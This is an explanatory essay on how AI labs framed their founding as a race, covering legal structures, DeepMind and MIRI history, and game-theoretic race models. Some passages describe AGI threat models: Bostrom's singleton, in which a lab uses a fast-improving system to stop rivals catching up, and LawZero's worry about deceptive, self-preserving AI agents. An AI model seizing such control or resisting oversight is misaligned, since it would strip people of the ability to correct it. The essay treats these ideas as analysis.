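# Race Framing in the Founding of AI Labs, and the Case for Non-Profit Routes to AGI

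## What the founders argued about, and the legal forms they chose from

Several of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems were founded by people who thought the technology was dangerous. They usually reasoned that someone would build it anyway, so it was better for someone careful to do it. Many of them also worried about what a company answerable only to investors might do with it, and looked for a legal form that would tie the company to the public good. Both concerns appear in a short email from 2015.

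On 25 May of that year Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The project would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers, support regulation, and pay its staff as a start-up would if it worked, but the technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation, and by December their talks had led to the founding of OpenAI. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit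 against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it with other messages from the court record.

Altman gives Musk a reason to compete with Google, but the non-profit is the only part of his argument that gives anyone else a reason to prefer the competitor.

Altman meant more by "AI" than the software of 2015. A month later he wrote to Musk about creating the first *general* AI, usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Each lab defines AGI slightly differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some newer labs aim beyond AGI for "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond the best human minds.

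Altman counted researchers in his email and did not mention compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute has since become the largest cost of a frontier lab, a developer of some of the most capable models in existence. Even a lab with nothing to sell needs a great deal of it. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has no product, for a reported $5 billion. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI expected the money to increase its compute tenfold within a year.

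### Three claims inside the race argument

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest in which it matters greatly who finishes first. Founders who talk this way usually claim that others are building the same thing, that the first to finish gains a lasting advantage, and that whether the outcome is good depends on who wins. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

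The easiest question to check is whether others are building AGI. In 2015 Google owned DeepMind, a London lab whose declared aim was AGI, so the rival Altman described was real. But his "almost definitely not" was a forecast about all of humanity, including governments, and he gave Musk no argument for it. The existence of a rival shows that stopping AGI development would take effort, but not that it is impossible, or that the rival would keep the same pace once a second well-funded lab entered the field.

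Most of the urgency comes from the supposed lasting advantage of building AGI first. If the lead lasted only about a year, a careful lab could accept coming second. In September 2017, during a quarrel over who would control OpenAI, the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Their fear makes sense only if the leader's advantage lasts, since close competitors would prevent any one lab from dominating.

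OpenAI has since moved away from this view, at least when discussing its own shares. In May 2025 it explained why it wanted a normal capital structure instead of the capped-profit one it had used since 2019, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the company's statement that the cap made sense when there "might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of many great AGI companies. OpenAI had an obvious motive to say this, since it wanted to attract investors. A crowded field today also doesn't prove that the field will stay crowded once AI does most of the research. Still, the statement makes it harder to justify speed with the reasoning of 2015.

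How much it matters who wins the race to AGI depends on which danger one fears. The winner might misuse AGI by keeping its power for a person, a company or a state, and that risk depends on the winner's motives and the checks on them. The winner might also build a system that nobody can control. Avoiding that takes skill and time for testing, and a race leaves less time for testing whoever is ahead.

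Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create an AGI dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared this worry and had the same one about Musk. They wrote to him that it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". They preferred to choose a structure that ruled out the danger rather than rely on anyone's character or on Musk's stated intentions.

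Together, the three claims form the counterweight argument that one should found a competing lab because nobody can stop AGI and a rival may misuse or mishandle it. The argument also requires the new lab to be better than the rival, and to stay better after it has grown large and taken other people's money. Founders tend to pass over this premise quickly. The choice of legal form matters because it can affect whether the premise holds.

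### What a charity may do, and who can hold it to its purpose

A US charity is usually a non-profit corporation formed under state law for a purpose such as science, education or the relief of poverty. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, exempts it from income tax, and donors can generally deduct their gifts. The charity has no owners, and the board of directors that runs it has a duty to pursue the purpose in its founding documents.

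Despite the name, a non-profit may charge fees, run a surplus and hold billions in investments, but it may not pay the surplus out to founders, directors or other insiders. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the non-distribution constraint in 1980 and argued that it is useful because of the donor's position. Someone who gives money for famine relief abroad cannot easily check what the money bought, and so has more reason to trust an organisation whose managers cannot keep what they fail to spend. The difficulty is extreme for AGI "for the benefit of humanity", because the people paying for it cannot inspect what they are paying for.

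A non-profit cannot pay out profits, so it cannot sell shares in them and has to fund itself through gifts, fees and loans. It can pay reasonable salaries, but it has no stock to hand out, and stock is how people at successful start-ups get rich. Altman's wish to offer start-up-like pay at a non-profit was therefore in tension with the legal form from the beginning, and a month later he suggested giving the researchers equity in Y Combinator instead. A charity's assets must also stay devoted to its purpose, so if it sells a business, it must get fair value and use the proceeds for that purpose.

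Shareholders watch the directors of an ordinary company because their own money is at stake. A charity has no shareholders, and its intended beneficiaries often cannot hold its directors to account. OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as its beneficiary, but that alone does not entitle anyone to sue. Oversight falls mainly to the state attorney general, who in California and Delaware is an elected official with many other duties. The tax authority can also penalise insiders who take too much from the charity, or withdraw its tax exemption.

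OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law academics Murray and Andhov (2026) recount that OpenAI negotiated with both for nearly a year before it reorganised in October 2025. They see Musk's own suit as a sign that private litigation is a poor substitute for oversight by attorneys general. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never reached the question of whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission.

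### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. It can sell shares, pay dividends and list on a stock exchange, and the non-distribution constraint does not apply to it.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public, states that its board must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and its specific purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

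In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the difference between a conventional corporation and a PBC. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a PBC could also have considered the effect on the forum.

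Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation may give up profit for its mission, but it is doubtful that anyone could make them do so. The law tells them to balance profit, the mission and the interests of people the company affects, but assigns no weights. It protects a decision that is informed, disinterested and not plainly unreasonable. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The public that the company is meant to benefit cannot sue.

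There is also little precedent. The listed PBCs that ABC News names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI labs. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### How a non-profit can control a company

A charity may own shares, so a non-profit can own all or part of a for-profit company. Ownership and control can differ, however, and at OpenAI they differ widely. The OpenAI Foundation, the original non-profit under a new name, holds about 26% of OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft holds 27%, and other investors and employees hold the rest. If control depended only on shareholdings, the other shareholders could outvote the Foundation.

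The Foundation's control rests on special rights. According to the *November update* from the campaigners at Not For Private Gain, the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, can remove them (though others can as well), and has approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the Foundation controls the business and that both have the same mission. Murray and Andhov accept that this is so in form, but regard OpenAI in practice as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. The documents cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on whether the Foundation's directors would stop a release when doing so would hurt the business.

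A decision that damages OpenAI would also shrink the money the Foundation has for charity, since almost all of the Foundation's wealth is a claim on the company's value. Its stake and its rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had begun that year with about $14 million on hand.

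Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of stock. The stock carries no right to profits but generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters that go to shareholders, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes, so public investors cannot outvote them.

### Six labs and their forms

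The table sets out what the founders of six labs feared when they started, and how the legal forms have changed.

| Lab | Founded | Founders | Rival or danger named at founding | Original form | Form in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Catastrophe from unsafe AGI; no rival company | UK private company | Part of Google, as Google DeepMind |
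| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others | Google and its lab DeepMind | Non-profit | PBC under the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others | Powerful models that are unreliable and opaque | PBC | Listed PBC; trust elects board majority |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk and a team of researchers | OpenAI and Google; AI trained to lie | Nevada benefit corporation | AI arm of SpaceX, a listed company |
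| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Short-term commercial pressure on safety | Private for-profit company | The same, with Nvidia as a shareholder |
| LawZero | 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Deceptive, self-preserving AI agents from commercial labs | Non-profit | Non-profit |

Much of the last column is recent. xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status in 2024. It merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk announced another name change, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

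SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit".

Musk appears in the table twice, first as a founder of OpenAI, which was a response to Google, and eight years later as the founder of xAI, a response to OpenAI. Sutskever also left OpenAI and started a for-profit company funded by investors. Only OpenAI and LawZero began as non-profits. At OpenAI, the non-distribution constraint now applies to the Foundation, while the company that trains the models can pay profits to its investors. LawZero, where Bengio is trying to build AI that does not pursue goals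 of its own, is the only one of the six labs where the constraint still covers the researchers.

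## 2000 to 2014: a charity and a start-up each plan to build AGI first

At least one non-profit set out to build AGI before OpenAI did. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a twenty-year-old self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose on its tax filings until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and Yudkowsky now campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

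### The charity's plan to outrun nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He hoped to achieve this with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence it gains each time to make the next redesign. His target date was 2010, though he would have preferred 2005.

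In this plan, Yudkowsky was racing against nanotechnology, meaning machinery built at the scale of molecules. He expected it to produce weapons that could kill everything on Earth, and he did not think anyone could count on holding it back until 2020. He wanted at least one greater-than-human mind to exist before then, with enough power to prevent the catastrophe. Being first mattered because one success would protect everyone, and there would be no recovering from a failure. Later founders kept much of this reasoning but saw a rival lab as the competitor instead of nanotechnology.

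It also made him hostile to regulation. Yudkowsky thought delay could be fatal, so he saw laws that slowed AI as dangerous and wrote that supporters should oppose them and evade any that passed. He even considered moving the project to Australia or China. Altman's 2015 proposal to Musk, by contrast, included support for regulation.

Yudkowsky at first thought that building AGI would take more than a small team. He wanted volunteers to write the core software in the open, and companies to build an industry on it because it would make programming cheaper. The charity would pay for the prototype and the final project. He thought foundation grants might be the best source of money at first, and hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of it. He imagined one or two full-time developers at the start and a couple of dozen staff later.

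Within months he had decided that the project needed far fewer resources. He explained in a note added after the institute's founding that new ideas about seed AI had changed his estimate. A private research team would now design the program, the industry might be unnecessary, and the institute had no plans to work in the open. A small team made sense because the seed AI would do most of the work of becoming intelligent, so people only had to write a good enough starting program. A charity could compete with anyone as long as progress was limited by ideas rather than compute.

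### Why the institute stopped trying to build

In the 2000 plan, the AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and Yudkowsky was content to let it. Over the next three years he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already tried to describe a design that would make an AI benevolent. For a while, the institute still intended to build AI itself. It announced its charitable status in April 2001, in a notice reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Its long-term purpose was still to bring about the Singularity directly, though it had also begun trying to persuade other projects of the case for Friendly AI.

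The change of mind undermined the case for speed. An AI with the wrong goals is a disaster whoever switches it on, so a well-meaning team gains nothing by finishing first unless it has worked out how to give the AI the right goals, and the institute had not done so. It cancelled its programming language for AI in 2003 and rewrote its official mission in 2007. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) presented the institute as a leader in studying AI's impact and as a meeting place for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, with an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, that drew about a thousand people.

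From 2013 the institute focused on mathematical safety research. In a strategy conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), its director Luke Muehlhauser compared the task to writing autopilot software, where engineers choose a design because it lets them guarantee how the system behaves. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge", a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. A team that insisted on guarantees would therefore start the race behind every team that did not. Yudkowsky grew more pessimistic over time. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and by 2023 he was publicly arguing for a halt.

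Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell questioned the institute's original premise in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which GiveWell (2011) published. He argued that the institute's work mattered only if AI made a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap past human ability. He expected people working with computers to outdo people working alone well before computers could work by themselves, including in the study of intelligence. New tools would then make the institute's early theories obsolete before AGI arrived. His argument also weakens the case for being first, since a lead matters less when everyone's tools are improving gradually.

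### DeepMind's founders and their first investor

DeepMind came out of the same circle. Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video-game designer before he earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. There he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family, had helped start a telephone helpline and worked on resolving social conflicts. The three founded the company in November 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

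Legg had described his fears a year earlier, on Halloween, in a London talk reported in Wood (2009), *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. He predicted that by the early 2020s powerful computers would be common and researchers would understand both deep learning networks and the way the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be building brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results that gave them access to the largest supercomputers of the day, but nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe. The scenario doesn't require anyone to be malicious, or even careless by the standards of the time. Two years later Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", a remark that NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* quoted when Google bought the company.

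Legg had partly explained in 2009 why someone who believed this might still start an AGI company. He criticised the Singularity Institute for betting on one heavily constrained design, which he thought almost certain to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop the ones that stalled. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then turn its full effort to safety once a team began to make serious progress. This is more practical than waiting for a proof, but it only works if the organisation can slow down at that moment without being overtaken, so it needs a comfortable lead or no rivals.

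Legg told TIME that when hiring, he used to bring up AGI and its dangers to see how people reacted, because many of them found the subject "completely bonkers" and he wanted colleagues who could think about it calmly.

The institute's connections brought in DeepMind's first large investor. Peter Thiel, who had made his fortune at PayPal and Facebook, funded the Singularity Summit. A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis recounts that at the 2010 summit Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year, and at a party at Thiel's house he talked about chess and the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider. That matches the figure in Hodson's *DeepMind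 and Google*, which is £1.4 million of the £2 million raised.

Legg, the company's chief theorist, worried mainly about unsafe AGI. Thiel, who provided most of the company's first money, did not share that worry. Hodson notes that Thiel had told the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was the Singularity taking too long to arrive.

### Why they chose a company

As a company, DeepMind could offer Thiel a financial return, which the Singularity Institute, a charity, could not. In the winter of 2005 to 2006, he led a campaign for the institute that matched other people's donations up to $100,000. His stake in DeepMind five years later was more than twenty times that amount. Thiel made further donations to the institute, but DeepMind's early investors made a return of 5,000% when Google bought the company.

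The other obvious place to build AGI was a university. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said he would have pursued AGI in academia if he had found no other way. But university researchers mostly work in small groups on their own grants. Hassabis wanted researchers as talented as those at a great university to work together on one programme with the drive of a start-up. By 2013 DeepMind had about fifty researchers and no product.

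This freedom had a time limit, because venture capital funds usually have to return money to their own backers within about ten years, and Hassabis was offering them a scientific project with no completion date. A company without revenue would eventually need a buyer or a billionaire willing to wait much longer.

### One careful team, and a principle for whoever wins

Hassabis did not want a race. He said at Stanford that if he had had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund. The best researchers would have criticised one another's ideas and tested each step. AGI might have come ten years later, but the public would have benefited in the meantime, because the researchers could have turned parts of the work into specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

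Hassabis said this in hindsight, with the race already under way, and the account is convenient for him. But Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, traces the idea to DeepMind's early years. Hassabis sometimes spoke then of gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded centre, a plan often compared to the Manhattan Project. Unlike CERN, which answers to its member states and publishes its results, the Manhattan Project worked in secret for one government that feared an enemy would build the bomb first.

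The hope for one team drew on the idea of a "singleton", the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the top that nobody can challenge. Suppose that AI which can improve AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few days. A project three months ahead of the next one would complete this transition before its rival began it, and could then use its system to stop anyone from catching up. If the transition takes ten years, a three-month lead matters very little. Bostrom examined these cases in *Superintelligence* (2014) and thought that a fast transition would probably leave one project in front, while a slow one could leave several.

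Assuming that one project might win everything, Bostrom proposed a common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted researchers and companies to adopt it early as a moral norm that could later become policy. A firm could adopt it and still make money, for instance by promising to share out any profits above an enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year. Hardly any firm expects to earn that much, so the promise would be easy to make.

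Bostrom argued for collaboration partly because a team that fears losing a race will spend less on safety than it would if it were alone. He and two colleagues had modeled this effect mathematically the year before. He said teams that worked together could take more time, share what they learned about controlling AI, divide the gains more fairly, and avoid the risk that a state would attack a rival's project before it succeeded. He thought a bargain was possible because the gains would be so vast that even a small share would give most people most of what they wanted, while competing for all of them risked getting nothing, or dying.

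This proposal is looser than Hassabis's. It can work with several labs, as long as none of them would lose much if another finished first. But nobody enforced Bostrom's principle, and a lab can endorse it while racing as hard as before. A founder who sincerely wants AGI to benefit all humanity, and doubts that the leading lab does, may even see the principle as a reason to compete.

### The sale to Google

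By 2013 DeepMind was looking for money again. Mallaby recounts that Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, pulled out of leading a $65 million round, and that DeepMind raised about $25 million instead. Hassabis was spending half his time on fundraising and hated it. Hodson, who relied largely on anonymous sources because Hassabis declined to be interviewed, writes that there was "plenty of cash on hand" and that Hassabis did not need to sell. The two accounts are compatible if the cash was enough for a research group of fifty but not for building AGI. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, made roughly this case to Hassabis, arguing that assembling the computing power could take most of a career and that Google already had it.

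Facebook also made an offer, which Hassabis has said was worth more. He turned it down after a dinner at which Mark Zuckerberg seemed just as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI.

Elon Musk, a small investor in DeepMind, tried to stop the sale. He told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", and worked with Luke Nosek, a Founders Fund partner on DeepMind's board, to find the money for a rival purchase. According to Mallaby, no formal terms reached the board. Musk may have helped to start the bidding, since the *Book Review* recounts that his boasting about his stake brought DeepMind to Page's attention.

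Google announced the purchase in January 2014 but did not publish a price. NZEdge put it at about $500 million, Hodson at $600 million and Mallaby at $650 million. Mallaby's figure is the closest to British reports of £400 million, about $660 million at the time.

Besides money, the founders had asked for a ban on military uses, control over their own research from London, and an ethics and safety board with authority over how Google used their technology. Hodson, citing a person familiar with the transaction, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which London barristers drew up before the deal closed. It gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind might build, but the founders soon found this arrangement too weak to rely on.

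The sale to Google solved DeepMind's money problem. Google's profits gave DeepMind's scientists years to do research without pressure to earn revenue, as Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* points out, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking capital in 2026.

### What the one-team plan needed

One team could build AGI without a race only if everyone else who could afford to try joined it or stayed out. Hassabis explained at Stanford that this is hard to sustain because the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all of them would do better if they all held back, but each does better by not holding back. A lab that takes longer to make its system safe falls behind one that just releases it.

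In 2010 most potential rivals stayed away because they did not take AGI seriously. DeepMind's plan confused the investors who heard it, and few researchers would discuss AGI in public. Hassabis recalls worrying, ten or fifteen years ago, about what would happen as more technology leaders realised how important AI would be. DeepMind's own work was helping them realise it. In December 2013 its researchers attracted the attention of large companies by showing a program that had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. A sceptical review of Mallaby's book in The Critic describes superintelligence as a fringe concern until money from Thiel, Musk, Page and the rationalist movement, the community that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing, took it mainstream.

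The plan also needed an owner whom others trusted, because people have little reason to stand aside and give up their own influence over AGI for a winner they fear. This condition failed first. Musk objected to Page's control before the sale had closed, and DeepMind's founders had enough doubts to write limits on Google into a contract. Musk defected afterwards by co-founding OpenAI in December 2015.

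Hassabis puts the turning point later, at the arrival of chatbots. He told the Stanford audience that they made AI a commercial product that anyone with enough money and engineers could scale up. This helps explain why the race became so fierce, but OpenAI was almost seven years old when it released ChatGPT.

A more trustworthy owner might not have prevented a rival lab. Hassabis invited Musk to join the oversight board, and Musk helped to found a competitor anyway. Mallaby suspects that Musk wanted nobody to build AGI if he could not do it himself. If so, only owning the lab himself would have satisfied him, and in 2017 his co-founders at OpenAI wrote to tell him why they could not accept that.

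## 2013: a mathematical model of a race between AI teams

Bostrom's claim that teams in a race would take fewer safety precautions came from a short technical report published three months before Google bought DeepMind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how many precautions a team would drop to build powerful AI before its rivals. Stuart Armstrong worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Carl Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. The report doesn't mention any companies, but it bears directly on the choice OpenAI's founders made two years later.

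### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

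The larger μ is, the more skill counts compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, two teams typically differ by about three points of skill, so dropping precautions rarely changes the result. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any completely safe team, however skilled.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who builds the AI if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

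Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They start with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to AI research at the time, since groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

These teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The benefit of cutting the corner is therefore εse/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. It wins those with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when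 the benefit equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Teams still take some precautions because each cut in safety makes their AI more likely to cause a disaster, which makes winning less valuable.

When μ = 1 and e = 1, a single team chooses complete safety because it has nobody to overtake, so the risk is 0. The risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams dislike each other half as much (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety and the risk falls from 50% to 0.

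### Why more information can raise the risk

A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' can adjust its safety to its chances of winning. Armstrong and colleagues found that a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s. Overtaking the leader is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stops trying to overtake when these are equal, so the leader can win with a safety level of up to Δ/e, which falls as the gap narrows.

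With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about capability. If they know neither their own nor each other's, they choose complete safety and the risk is 0. If each team knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If they know both, the risk is 42%, because the leader takes full precautions only when it is at least one point ahead, which happens in a quarter of races.

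In this model, the race is always safest when teams have no information about capabilities, but whether private or public capabilities are riskier depends on the parameters. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 56% risk when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. Extra teams always add risk when capabilities are public, and never reduce it when teams have no information. But if capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

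### What a founder does to n and e

A founder who starts a competing lab raises n. Winning over staff and donors by describing the rival as a tyrant is likely to raise e too. When μ and e are both 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, the second lab adds the most risk, raising it from 0 to 50%. A third raises it to 67% and a fourth to 75%.

In that case n and e affect the risk only through their product. If a new lab joined two others, the risk would stay the same if its arrival cut everyone's enmity by a third. Founders who start a lab because they distrust the leader are unlikely to reduce enmity that much, unless they can convince the leader that it would lose little if their lab won.

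A non-profit may have an advantage here, because a rival that expects to share in the benefits has less reason to fear losing. A believable promise to distribute them widely would therefore lower e, the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which they sum up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." OpenAI similarly promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. That would reduce n, the number of teams, by one.

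### The developer the founders feared

The model assumes that a lone developer would be perfectly safe, so it leaves out the careless or despotic lone developer that OpenAI's founders feared. Every team understands the danger equally well and dislikes disaster equally. Despotism appears only as the enmity of the losing teams, e. Because e cannot exceed 1, the model also leaves out anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

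The model's scoring rule still allows a rough test of the counterweight argument. Suppose μ is 1 and a lone developer always works at a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A second lab then enters, with skill drawn from the same range. If it insists on complete safety, it wins only 2% of the time. If it instead chooses the safety level that minimizes the overall risk, about 0.53, it wins 22% of the time and the risk falls from 80% to about 73%.

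The careful lab therefore reduces the overall risk only slightly, and it still runs a 47% risk itself whenever it wins. The reduction also depends on the first developer's behaviour staying the same. If the competition lowers the first developer's safety from 0.2 to 0.1, the overall risk is about 83%, which is higher than if the second lab had never existed.

The result is much better for the founders if skill matters more than skimping on safety. With μ = 5, the second lab can take full precautions and still win 35% of the time, which lowers the risk from 80% to 52%. The counterweight argument therefore depends on a talented team being able to compete while being careful. It also depends on the existing developer being very dangerous, because a newcomer could not reduce the risk much if that developer were already fairly safe.

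The 2013 model leaves out several other things that could strengthen or weaken this case. In the model, safety only slows a team down, although in practice customers may prefer a system that reliably does what they want. Each team chooses once and never sees how the others respond. The teams have no regulator and cannot make a binding agreement.

### Whether the payoffs make it a race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, questions whether fear of a rival is a good enough reason to build AI. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two sides. A side loses one unit by building weapons, but if it builds alone, it takes ten units from the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Hassabis described, so each side does better by building weapons, whether or not the other does.

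Grace then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything, which costs each side ten units. The table shows one side's expected payoffs.

| | Other side builds | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −6 | −1 |
| This side holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is building or holding back. With these payoffs, building is better whatever the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is better whatever the rival does if it is above 90%. Grace invented the numbers to show that the same technology can produce different games, so the thresholds are not estimates for real AI.

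The middle range partly supports the counterweight argument. A founder who is certain that Google will build AGI gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. But in the game, the chance of destruction is 50% whether one side builds or both do, and the 2013 model gives a reason to expect that a second builder would increase it.

The founder may also do better by working on safety than by building AI. Grace tried a more complicated model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, the rival has somewhat worse values and puts everything into speed. The best response is still to spend everything on safety, even though that guarantees losing the race, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This depends on the rival using the research, so a founder who thinks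 the rival would ignore it has a stronger case for competing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people do from what their incentives reward. If cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates, that doesn't show that any of them should want one.

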